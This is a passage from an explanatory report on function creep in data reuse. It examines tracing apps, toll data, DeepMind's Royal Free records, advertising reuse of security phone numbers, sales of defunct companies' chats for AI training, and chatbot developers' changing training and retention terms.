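Politicians have tried to change the law to give police access to toll data, usually after a killing. Interior minister Wolfgang Schäuble called for this in 2005, after a lorry driver had killed a car-park attendant. A later interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, raised the idea again in coalition talks in 2013. The best argument for access came in 2017, when Austrian toll records helped police identify a lorry driver who had murdered a woman in Endingen, in south-west Germany. The same investigators would have been barred from using German toll data. None of these demands led parliament to lift the ban.

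The Endingen case shows that a strict purpose limit makes some crimes harder to solve. But the limit also meant that supporters of police access had to propose a change in public and persuade a majority, whereas police in Singapore and Western Australia needed only a power they already had. Germany's statistics office also uses aggregated toll data to publish an index of lorry mileage as an early indicator of industrial output.

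### Exposure notification

Apple and Google took a technical approach. In 2020 they built a system called exposure notification into their phones' software, and health authorities in many countries based their apps on it. It works in these steps:

1. Each phone generates a random key every day and uses it to derive short identifiers, which it broadcasts by Bluetooth and replaces every 10 to 20 minutes.
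2. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive for about two weeks.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload their recent daily keys to a server.
4. Every other phone downloads the uploaded keys, works out which identifiers they would have produced and looks for them in its own list. If it finds a match that lasted long enough at close range, it warns its owner.

The server never receives a list of who met whom. If police ordered its operator to hand over data, they would get random keys from people who had tested positive. If they seized a phone, they could find the identifiers it had received, but could not tell whose they were without more information, such as the matching keys and the phones that had generated them.

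In May 2021, Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz (2021), the office of the state's premier, explained why the state was keeping Luca even though Germany already had a similar app, the Corona-Warn-App. The Corona-Warn-App collected no personal contact data, so health offices could not use it to find people. This prevented reuse of the data but also limited contact tracing. The app could warn contacts, but officials could not telephone them or check that they stayed at home.

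Some governments soon added a check-in feature for venues, which worked outside the Apple and Google system, according to 9to5Mac. In April 2021 the two companies blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to upload the list of places they had visited. The companies' terms barred apps that used exposure notification from collecting location data. This safeguard depended on two companies refusing a government, and they could have changed their terms.

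In 2021 the privacy firm AppCensus found that Android phones were writing the identifiers to a system log that some pre-installed apps could read. AppCensus had no evidence that any app had collected them, and Google issued a fix.

### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

In the hospital records case, the pressure to reuse data came from a partnership rather than the police. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, agreed to work with DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury. The app used a standard health service formula, not machine learning. To test it, the trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, including people who had never had a kidney problem.

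Patients had given the hospital their information for treatment. British doctors can share records with others treating the same patient without asking each time, because they can assume the patient would agree. The trust relied on this implied consent for "direct care", but Streams was not yet helping to treat anyone during the tests. Fiona Caldicott, then the health service's national data guardian, advised in 2017 that the purpose of the transfer had been to test the app, so implied consent was not an appropriate basis for it.

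The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, announced on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act in several respects. It found that patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records and that the trust had not told them enough about it. It was also not persuaded that a test needed 1.6 million records. The regulator did not fine the trust, which signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an audit. The trust could continue to use Streams, which was by then in clinical use.

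The meaning of "direct care" expanded from treating a patient to testing a product that might later help treat patients, just as "improving our services" can expand to cover almost any use of a chat. The trust's contract with DeepMind limited what the company could do with the records, but it could not give the trust the legal basis it lacked for sharing them. The people who might have objected did not know about the transfer until *New Scientist* reported its scale in 2016, months after it had begun.

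### Comparing the cases

| System | Original promise | Pressure | How the data moved, or could have | Main safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Contact tracing only | Murder case | Existing police power | Ministers' word; from 2021, a law with exceptions | Police used data once before the disclosure; law now permits serious cases |
| SafeWA | Contact tracing only | Murder and other investigations | Orders for business records | Government's word; from June 2021, a strict law | Police received data three times before the law |
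| COVIDSafe | Contact tracing only | Little known demand | Incidental collection by intelligence agencies | Criminal penalties, priority over other laws, inspections | No evidence of deliberate misuse; database deleted |
| Luca | Contact tracing only | Search for witnesses to a death | Health office cooperated with police | Purpose limit in law; two-party encryption | Police received 21 people's details; officials disagreed about legality |
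| Lorry toll | Toll collection only | Investigations of serious crimes | Court order in 2003 | Explicit ban on seizure since 2004 | Ban survived a court test and repeated political demands |
| Exposure notification | Anonymous warnings | Governments wanted location histories | Proposed app update | No central contact list; companies' terms | Companies blocked the update |
| Royal Free | Patient care | Testing a new app | Broad reading of "direct care" | Data protection law; contract | Regulator found breaches but imposed no fine |

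The safeguards differed most clearly in how they dealt with existing powers. Ministers' promises in Singapore and Western Australia gave way to general police powers that the ministers had overlooked or underestimated. Luca's purpose limit was a law, but prosecutors still weighed it against other interests. The COVIDSafe and toll acts left less room for this because they expressly overrode other laws. A chatbot company's privacy policy is closer to the ministers' promises, since a company cannot exempt its logs from a valid court order, though it can decide not to keep them.

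Seven cases are not enough to establish how much each safeguard contributed. COVIDSafe had the strictest law of the tracing apps, but it also held little data that police wanted, which might explain its clean record as much as the law does. Most of the pandemic systems closed within a few years, before successive governments could reconsider the limits on them, as German governments have done with the road toll.

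The table cannot show how common function creep is, because it includes only cases that became public. A parliamentary question revealed police access to TraceTogether data, a routine audit revealed police access to SafeWA data, and journalists revealed the scale of the Royal Free transfer. Similar reuse elsewhere may have stayed hidden, and systems whose data was used only as promised attract little reporting. The absence of reported misuse is stronger evidence of compliance for COVIDSafe, where inspectors looked for misuse, than for systems that nobody examined.

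## Commercial cases: phone services, security data, dating photos and closed companies

In most of the public-sector cases, one organisation held the data and another wanted it. A company often wants to reuse data it already holds, so it can begin without asking anyone. Some companies planned both uses before they collected any data. Function creep requires a system to change, so these cases are weak examples of it, even if the people who supplied the data never knew about the second use.

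### GOOG-411 and reCAPTCHA

Google launched GOOG-411, a free phone service for finding businesses, in the United States in April 2007. A caller said a city and the name or type of a business, and speech recognition software found the listing and connected the call. That October Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, told the trade magazine InfoWorld that she was sceptical the service would make money. She said Google's speech experts needed recordings of many different people talking, and GOOG-411 was a way to get them. Google closed the service in November 2010, by which time the company offered voice search on phones.

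Each call gave Google much the same material as a chatbot's interaction log: a recording of a real request and, if the caller accepted the listing, a sign that the software had recognized it correctly. But Mayer was describing the service's purpose only six months after its launch, so there was little function creep. Disclosure is the better objection, because purpose limitation requires a purpose to be explicit as well as original, and someone phoning for a pizza would not have read Mayer's explanation in InfoWorld.

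reCAPTCHA also had two purposes from the start. A CAPTCHA is a small test that websites use to keep out automated programs, for example by asking visitors to type distorted letters. Luis von Ahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to put this effort to use. Their version, launched in 2007, showed two words. The system already knew one of them and used it to decide whether the visitor was human. The other came from a scanned book or newspaper and had defeated text-recognition software. If the visitor typed the known word correctly, reCAPTCHA counted their reading of the unknown word as a vote, and it accepted a reading once enough visitors agreed. The inventors explained all this in the journal *Science* in 2008 and reported that visitors had deciphered more than 440 million words in a year.

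The second purpose then changed. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, and by 2012 it was showing visitors house numbers from its Street View photos. Later versions asked people to pick out pictures of a given object, and Google said the answers helped it build machine-learning datasets. The puzzle changed only slightly for visitors, but their work moved from transcribing old print to labelling images for AI. This gradual change is closer to Koops's definition of function creep than the original design was.

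A Massachusetts woman sued Google in 2015 for having her transcribe a word without pay or notice. A federal judge in California dismissed the case the next year, partly because she had not shown that typing one extra word harmed her in a way the law recognised. People have little reason to sue over a few seconds of work, however valuable their combined work is to the company.

### Phone numbers for account security

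Facebook and Twitter asked users for phone numbers to protect their accounts and then used the numbers for advertising. One such protection is two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, often a code that the service sends by text message. Phone numbers are also useful to advertisers because a shop can upload its customers' numbers to a platform, which then shows the shop's advertisements to users with matching numbers. A platform can match more people if it holds more numbers.

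In 2018 researchers at Northeastern University and Princeton University tested whether Facebook targeted advertisements using phone numbers that users had provided for security. They added a phone number to an account only for two-factor authentication, then acted as an advertiser and uploaded the same number in a customer list. Within weeks they could target an advertisement at the account. Facebook confirmed the practice.

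In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, alleged that Facebook had asked users for their phone numbers for security without properly disclosing that it would also use them for advertising. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the whole case, most of which concerned other alleged breaches of a 2012 privacy order. The settlement also banned Facebook from using phone numbers collected for a security feature to target advertisements.

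Twitter said in October 2019 that it had inadvertently used phone numbers and email addresses in the same way. According to the FTC, Twitter had asked users for these details for security, and more than 140 million had provided them since 2013. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and to offer two-factor authentication that does not require a phone number.

If Twitter's explanation is accurate, nobody there had to approve a new purpose, because the advertising software could read the numbers and nothing in the database marked them as off limits. The limits promised on a sign-up screen apply to software only if engineers build them in. Chat logs carry the same risk, because an engineer who copies a conversation into a new database may leave behind the user's training choice if the company stores it separately.

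These are clearer cases of incompatible secondary use than GOOG-411, because the platforms had given users a specific reason for collecting the numbers. They are less clearly cases of creep, because that depends on when someone at each company first knew about the advertising use, and neither company went to trial over it. The practice may have made people less safe, since anyone who learned of it had a reason not to turn on two-factor authentication.

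### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress, some of them suicidal. It has run since 2013 and uses its records to train volunteers and to decide which messages need the fastest reply. In 2018 it created Loris, a company that sold software to help customer service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity owned part of Loris and gave it de-identified crisis conversations to learn from.

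Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. The charity replied that it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms of service. Each conversation began with a link to these terms, and texters could ask for their data to be deleted by texting "LOOFAH". Three days after the report, following public criticism, the charity stopped sharing data with Loris and asked it to delete the data it already had.

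Unlike the second purposes of GOOG-411 and reCAPTCHA, this one came years after the charity began collecting conversations. Staff used the conversations to teach volunteers to calm people down, and then a related company used them to teach call-centre workers to do much the same.

The best argument for the arrangement was that a charity earning money from a company it partly owns can answer more people in crisis. No evidence emerged that anyone had re-identified a texter, but under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the recipient of the data and the aims of the setting also matter, and people had written these messages to get help in an emergency. Their agreement to the terms of service is also hard to rely on, because someone thinking about suicide is unlikely to open a link and read them.

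Publicity ended the arrangement, whereas consent and de-identification, the charity's two safeguards, had permitted it.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

Dating photos also reached a facial recognition developer through financial ties, this time in breach of a written promise. The fullest account is the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* against the owner of OkCupid, a dating app, and an affiliate in Match Group, which bought the app in 2011. Both defendants settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

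In September 2014 the chief executive of Clarifai, an AI company, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for large sets of users' photos. "OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai did no business with OkCupid, but all of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave the company access to nearly three million photos, along with the users' locations and demographic details. OkCupid's president and its chief technology officer were directly involved.

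Clarifai paid nothing for the photos and provided no service in return. It signed no formal agreement, so no contract limited how it could use or share them, or required it to delete them. The Royal Free hospital trust had at least restricted by contract what DeepMind could do with patients' records.

OkCupid's privacy policy at the time did not allow the transfer. The company said it might share personal information with service providers, business partners and other companies in its group, or to meet a legal obligation. Before sharing it in any other case, OkCupid would tell users and let them opt out. Clarifai was not in any of these categories, and OkCupid did not tell users about the transfer.

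OkCupid's users had posted their photos for possible partners, who would look at a few profiles to decide whom to meet. Clarifai wanted millions of faces to develop its software. Its products can identify people and estimate their age, race and gender, and it has worked for the US military, as The Next Web noted. People who were happy for strangers to see their photos may still object to the photos being used to build facial recognition software.

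#### Eleven years to deletion

The public learned of the transfer from a 2019 report in *The New York Times*. According to the FTC, executives at Match and OkCupid had prepared a statement for the newspaper that obscured what had happened, and OkCupid told worried users that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false.

The FTC demanded documents from Match in 2020. Two years later it was still asking a court to enforce the demand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Faces Probe Over Dating Photos’ Alleged Use in Database* (2022). Match wanted the proceedings kept secret, as Biometric Update reported in *Match.com wants FTC court proceedings over users’ biometric data privacy kept quiet*. The court enforced the demand. The FTC also alleged that the companies had tried to obstruct its investigation.

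A private lawsuit against Clarifai had already failed. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their facial data without consent, but a federal court there found that it had no jurisdiction over Clarifai. The National Law Review reported that the company had only two customers in the state, whose purchases totaled seven cents.

The settlement came on 30 March 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete OkCupid users' information, or what the app's privacy settings do. They must report on their compliance after one year and create certain records for ten years. The order expires after twenty years and covers OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, but not Match's other apps, such as Tinder and Hinge.

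The order contains no fine. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explained that the FTC cannot impose one for a first offence of this type. Facebook and Twitter had to pay because the FTC accused them of violating earlier orders. The order also forbids only misrepresentation, so it would not stop OkCupid from giving photos to AI developers if the company changed its policy to say that it does, though other laws might.

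Clarifai was not a party to the case, and the order did not require it to delete anything, although regulators have ordered other companies to delete models. Clarifai still certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had never shared the data with third parties. Trahan welcomed this but criticised the FTC for settling for less.

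These assurances come only from Clarifai, which has not said how long it used the models. It held the photos for more than eleven years before deleting them. If a customer used one of the models during that time to label images for a new system, deleting the model would not have affected the customer's system. No public evidence shows whether this happened.

The transfer was a single deliberate act, so it lacks the gradual steps typical of function creep. But it meets the part of Koops's definition about hidden change, because OkCupid denied the new use for years, so nobody could challenge it.

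### Selling the records of closed companies

In 2026 a market developed for the internal records of companies that were shutting down. cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, sold 13 years of Slack messages, along with task records, emails and the contents of employees' online drives. Its former chief executive, Shanna Johnson, said the money helped the company pay its last bills, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, an extract from a Forbes report. SimpleClosure, a firm that handles the paperwork of closing start-ups, brokered the sale.

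Buyers use the records to build simulated workplaces, which the industry calls reinforcement learning gyms. 凤凰网's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an example of what they look for. An employee reports that they cannot log in to a website, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email records the solution, and a code repository contains the repair. Together these records show how people solved the problem from beginning to end.

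A developer can turn this into an exercise for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software:

1. The developer fills imitation inboxes, chat channels and file stores with the company's records, leaving out the solution.
2. The agent receives the original problem and tries to solve it by reading messages, opening files and changing code.
3. Software or a human judge scores the result, for instance by testing whether the login now works.
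4. The developer uses the scores for reinforcement learning.

The irrelevant messages are useful too. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a simulated holding company for agents to practise in, told Forbes that AI developers need the noise of real workplaces to test models accurately. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* cites a report by The Information that leaders at Anthropic discussed spending up to $1 billion on such simulations.

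No company has released tests showing whether real records train better agents than invented ones, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of that magazine's reporting. In *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, Landymore asks whether a failed company is the best place for AI to learn business. This matters less for small tasks such as fixing logins, which a company can do well even if it runs out of money.

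#### Prices and number of sales

The reported prices range from thousands of dollars to millions:

| Company | Records | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A crypto start-up run by Keelan Miskell | Code, and workspace data from Google, Notion, Figma and Slack | About $25,000 for the code; probably about $15,000 for the rest |
| cielo24 | Messages, tasks, emails and files from 13 years | "Hundreds of thousands of dollars" |
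| Warmly, an AI start-up | Chats, code, files and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 offered; Warmly refused |
| Spirit Airlines | About 100 million emails and 500 million items from the chat program Microsoft Teams, plus staff records and code | $10 million |

Warmly was being sold to the software company HubSpot, not closing. Eight days after Warmly announced the sale, Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, offered to buy or license Warmly's internal records.

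Most sales are much smaller than cielo24's. According to Gizmodo, SimpleClosure said in April 2026 that it had handled nearly 100 deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Landymore put the total at just over $1 million, which would mean an average near the bottom of that range. The range cannot cover every sale, because cielo24's price is above it.

By October SimpleClosure's sales platform, Asset Hub, had handled more than 150 deals, and the firm expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year. It said 47% of its deals now included a sale of code or data. Protege, another data seller, had handled at least $100 million of data deals by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Not all of those deals were necessarily for workplace records. These figures come from firms that benefit if founders believe their archives are valuable.

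#### What sellers remove

In *For data asset buyers*, SimpleClosure promises to remove personal data (such as names, addresses and phone numbers), passwords and other sensitive information. It told Forbes in April that it was still testing parts of Asset Hub because removing this information was technically difficult.

A message can identify its writer without any of those details. If someone on a team of five asked to swap Thursday shifts because of chemotherapy, former colleagues would know who wrote the message. Thorough cleaning also makes the data less useful. An agent cannot learn who approves invoices if every name becomes the same blank, so a buyer would prefer consistent substitutes, such as "Employee 12". But consistent substitutes would link all of one person's messages and make that person easier to recognise.

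Bobby Samuels, the chief executive of Protege, which sells data, told Forbes that if anonymisation went wrong, buyers could see what individuals had done, and details could leak into a model's output. SimpleClosure has not published an error rate for its data cleaning, and outsiders cannot easily check the results because the datasets are private.

#### The Spirit Airlines sale

The sale of Spirit Airlines' records was far larger and more public. The airline stopped flying in May 2026, and in August Google won a bankruptcy auction for its data by bidding $10 million. Mercor had bid $7.5 million. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported that Spirit would de-identify the data and that the buyer would promise not to re-identify it. A rival later offered $12.5 million, according to TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business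 data from Spirit Airlines*. The package included more than a million time card records and about 176,000 employee records, but no customer or loyalty data.

The flight attendants' union objected that the privacy terms had been written with customers in mind, although most of the data concerned employees. AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google* quotes the union as arguing that staff records were far more confidential but had far less protection. The union asked the court to exclude all flight attendants' data. Google told Fortune (2026) that the data would not include the kind of personal information that worried the union.

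After 121 members of Congress also criticised the sale, Google accepted tighter terms. It agreed to leave out health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, must review the data after it is de-identified. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and the judge approved the sale on 17 November.

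The union won exclusions and an outside check that were missing from the original terms. It did not get everything it asked for, since flight attendants' emails and chats can still be part of the sale. It was able to win these changes because a bankruptcy court had to approve the sale, which gave the union notice, a hearing and time to object.

#### The position of former employees

Workers at small start-ups rarely have a union, and a founder who closes a company outside bankruptcy does not need a judge's approval to sell its archive. Workers often do not know about such sales, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026). The archive may also contain messages from customers and suppliers.

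Sellers can argue that employees wrote the messages on company accounts as part of their paid work. Founders also often have debts when they close a company, and a sale can help repay them. These are fair arguments for selling code and procedures, but they are weaker for chat, where colleagues also discuss illness, pay and each other. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes that such messages are not generic data because they concern "identifiable people".

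These sales show later drift much more clearly than GOOG-411 does. The oldest messages in cielo24's archive were written years before anyone was training AI agents to do office work, so neither the company nor its staff could have planned for this use. When a company closes, its former employees also lose the employer that would normally have to answer their complaints. While a company still exists, its managers can refuse to sell, as Warmly's chief executive did each time a data firm approached him.

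## What AI companies' terms say about chats and how they have changed

A chatbot company already holds its users' chats and can give itself permission to train on them by changing its terms, whereas data firms had to persuade founders to sell their archives. Chatbot companies' terms are public, so outsiders can compare them between companies and over time.

### The Stanford study

In 2025, King and colleagues at Stanford University compared six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The sample does not include xAI, which makes Grok.

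The team started with each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed the links to pages about its chatbot. Because some of these pages were vague, they also opened an account with each chatbot and gathered the documents linked at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They collected 28 documents in total. Team members labelled passages by hand by topic, such as retention or sharing, and a colleague reviewed each person's labels. Most of the labels came from California's consumer privacy law, and the team added others for practices that privacy laws do not describe, such as the use of training data.

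Their main finding was that all six developers appeared to train on consumer chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot, which told users that the company might review and keep their interactions to improve its AI models.

Some developers also trained on data from their other products. Microsoft listed data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with its ads. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, though not private messages, so a person could supply training data to Meta without using its chatbot.

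Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Meta set no fixed limit and said it kept information as long as it needed to in order to provide its products, obey the law or protect its own or others' interests. Long retention makes function creep easier because a company can only reuse data it still has.

Four of the six developers appeared to train on children's chats. Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI described no separate treatment for teenagers' chats, and King and colleagues inferred that these companies probably trained on them by default. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic did not accept anyone under 18 but did not check ages at sign-up. It has since said in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that it may ask users to confirm their age.

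Several of these findings depend on how King and colleagues read ambiguous wording. When developers wrote that they "may" train on something, as they often do, the team assumed that they did unless the developer explicitly ruled it out. This is a reasonable reading of a document written to keep a company's options open, but a company can reserve a right that it never uses. It can also do things that its policy forbids, as OkCupid did when it gave users' photos to Clarifai.

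The study also contradicts itself in places. According to the text, Google may train on uploaded images and Amazon lets 13-year-olds open accounts, but the summary tables show the opposite for both. A footnote reverses the direction of Anthropic's 2025 change. These may be slips, and they do not affect the main finding, but any single table entry is worth checking against the company's own page before relying on it.

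King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one user from the chats they received. Readers could not have learned this from Meta's policy. Microsoft was the only one of the six companies to describe removing specific kinds of personal data from chats, but readers cannot tell how well it removes names, addresses and health details before training.

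### Anthropic's change in 2025

For most of the study, Anthropic was the exception. In an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, it promised not to train on a chat unless its safety systems flagged it, the user reported it, or the user explicitly opted in. Loizos (2025) reports in *Anthropic users face a new choice* that the company also told consumers it would delete their chats from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions.

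On 28 August 2025 Anthropic reversed the default. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, and the coding tool Claude Code when people used it through those plans. Existing users saw a pop-up with the training switch already on. Anthropic first gave them until 28 September to decide, then extended the deadline to 8 October. After that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

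| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | Only if the user opted in | Unless the user switches it off |
| Retention of ordinary chats | 30 days | Five years if the user allows training; otherwise 30 days |
| Chats flagged by safety systems | Available for training safety models; up to two years' retention | The same |
| Feedback | Available for training; ten years' retention in 2024 | Available for training; five years' retention |

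One retention period therefore became shorter, since Anthropic had kept feedback for ten years in 2024.

The new terms apply to new chats and to old ones that a user resumes. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the material the company may use includes "the entire related conversation". If a user added one question to a chat from 2024, the company could apparently use all the user's earlier messages in that chat too.

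Anthropic's two main reasons were that real chats would help its safety systems detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless conversations, and would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. Loizos thought this left out competition, because Anthropic needs the same kind of data as OpenAI and Google. Both explanations could be true. But the safety argument for the change is weaker than it might seem, because the old terms already let Anthropic train its safety models on flagged chats. The additional chats would mainly provide examples of harmless conversation.

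Critics objected more to the design of the pop-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button above a small switch that was easy to miss. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Anthropic said it was "giving users the choice", but the old terms had already allowed people to opt in to training. Under the new design, people who clicked "Accept" without reading further opted in as well.

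The Decoder also argued that the design broke European law because a pre-ticked box does not count as consent under the GDPR. That argument applies only if Anthropic needed consent. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, noted that the company's policy refers to a "legitimate interest" in making sure that AI benefits society. If that is the lawful basis for training, a regulator would instead have to weigh the company's interest against its users' rights.

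This is a weak case of function creep under Koops's definition, because Anthropic announced the new use by email, in a public post and in the app, and people disputed it.

### GitHub's change in 2026

GitHub had told Copilot users that it did not train on data from any plan, though a setting let it collect prompts and suggestions for "product improvements", according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026). On 25 March 2026 it announced that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. Students and teachers are exempt, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*.

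Besides what a programmer types to Copilot, the data GitHub lists includes the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the repository's structure and how the programmer moves around in it. File names alone can be revealing, for example if a folder is named after an unannounced product. According to The New Stack's *GitHub will train AI models on your Copilot data* (2026), GitHub may keep this material for up to five years, though it says the period is often shorter.

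GitHub may also share the data with its owner, Microsoft, and other companies in its corporate group, which may use it to develop their own AI. A user's opt-out also applies to these companies. GitHub promises not to give the data to outside AI developers to train their own models. It reserves the right to add more products to the programme.

GitHub users who had already turned off data collection for product improvements stayed opted out of training. This protected them, because GitHub could have added a new switch and set it to "on" for everyone. GitHub safely assumed that people who had refused the older, narrower use would also refuse training. But it also treated users who hadn't opted out as having agreed to training, although they had at most accepted product improvements and may never have seen the setting.

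GitHub justified the change by pointing to the better results it had obtained from Microsoft employees' data and to "established industry practices". The second justification gets stronger each time another company adopts the practice. After Anthropic's change, none of the six developers in the Stanford study still asked consumers to opt in, so GitHub could describe a default-on setting as normal.

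Many programmers disagreed. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* counted 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on GitHub's discussion page soon after the announcement. These responses came from a tiny, self-selected fraction of the more than 26 million users GitHub reports, so they indicate what the objections were but not how many people shared them. According to The New Stack, a common complaint was that GitHub required people to opt out instead of asking them to opt in. Others found the opt-out instructions contradictory or objected that businesses were exempt. One user praised GitHub for showing a notification banner, saying most companies would have kept quiet.

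### Terms in late 2026

Anthropic has revised its privacy policy several times since the 2025 change. The latest version took effect on 10 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, and users can still opt out of training. The table below compares consumer terms. The entries for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon show the terms in May 2025, as King and colleagues recorded them. They found that developers typically exclude business data, but did not give details for each company.

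| Developer | Date | Default | Opt-out | Retention of ordinary chats | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2026 | On | Switch in settings | Five years if training is on; otherwise 30 days | Excluded, apart from submitted feedback |
| OpenAI | 2026 | On | Switch in settings | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Excluded unless the customer opts in |
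| Google | 2026 | On | Turning off saved activity | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for reviewed chats | Typically excluded |
| Microsoft | May 2025 | On | Available | Not indefinite | Typically excluded |
| Meta | May 2025 | On | No clear route | No fixed limit | Typically excluded |
| Amazon | May 2025 | Apparently on | None specified | Indefinite for some chats | Typically excluded |

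The companies' defaults are much the same, but opting out of training is easier with some than with others. OpenAI lets users keep their chat history when they opt out (*What if I want to keep my history on*), while Google requires Gemini users to give up saved chats.

OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues call this guilt-shaming, because someone who turns it off appears to be refusing to help other people. They recommend that lawmakers require developers to ask users to opt in.

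Some companies also let users keep a single conversation out of training. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats as long as they remain temporary, and Anthropic does not train on incognito chats even if the user has allowed training in general. Ana could leave the default on for recipes and use a temporary chat to ask about lithium, but she would have to remember to open one before she started typing.

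### What an opt-out does not cover

A user who opts out can still supply training data in several ways, and feedback is the easiest to overlook. When a Claude user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, whatever the user's training setting. It first separates the conversation from the user's ID and does not combine it with the person's other chats.

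Fixing a bad answer and training a general model are different uses of a conversation. A company can reasonably argue that someone who reports a bad answer wants it fixed, but a person who has opted out of training has already objected to the second use. A developer could respect both wishes by adding a checkbox to the feedback form that lets users permit training on the conversation.

Chats flagged by safety systems are another exception. Anthropic may use them to train models that detect abuse, to enforce its rules or to "advance our safety research", according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* This exception is easier to defend than the one for feedback, because if opting out also kept chats from the safety team, people planning fraud would opt out and the team would lose the examples it most needs.

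The exception has two weaknesses. First, classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic hopes to flag fewer harmless conversations, so some people who have opted out must be supplying training data because of false alarms. Second, "safety research" is a broad purpose, particularly at a company that describes itself as "an AI safety and research company". In the older privacy policy, Anthropic said it used flagged content to train "internal generative models" as well as classifiers. It removed the user ID first but could reconnect the content to the user to enforce its rules, so the data was not anonymous.

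Anthropic does not train on raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, but users may not realize that text they copy from a Drive document into the chat becomes part of the conversation.

An opt-out may also not fully cover earlier chats. Suppose Ana opts out on 1 June, having chatted throughout May. If she uses Claude, Anthropic will leave her May chats out of training runs that begin after that date, but not out of a run already in progress. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations, and GitHub says that once a user opts out it stops collecting data "from that point forward", so neither promise clearly keeps the May data out of a later run.

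Anthropic's promise is the strongest of the three, but keeping it requires matching stored chats to the person who has opted out. That is difficult if the chats have been thoroughly de-identified, because the company can no longer tell which ones to withdraw.

No company promises to remove a chat's influence from a finished model. All training examples adjust the same weights, and King and colleagues describe isolating the effect of any one example as practically impossible. This makes a default-on training setting more consequential than most defaults, which users can reverse with little loss. A Copilot user who discovered the setting on 24 July 2026 had already supplied three months of data and may not be able to take any of it back.

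### Why business accounts have better protection

Anthropic and GitHub left business customers out of the changes to their terms. Anthropic's exclusion covers its work, government and education products, and companies that use its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. OpenAI's exclusion covers ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and its API.

King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy by default. The default depends on the customer's contract, though, not simply on payment, since subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, Claude Max and Copilot Pro+ also pay and still have to opt out. GitHub explained that its agreements with Business and Enterprise customers prohibit it from training on their Copilot data. It could change the consumer terms with a month's notice, but to train on business customers' data it would have to renegotiate those agreements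 or break them.

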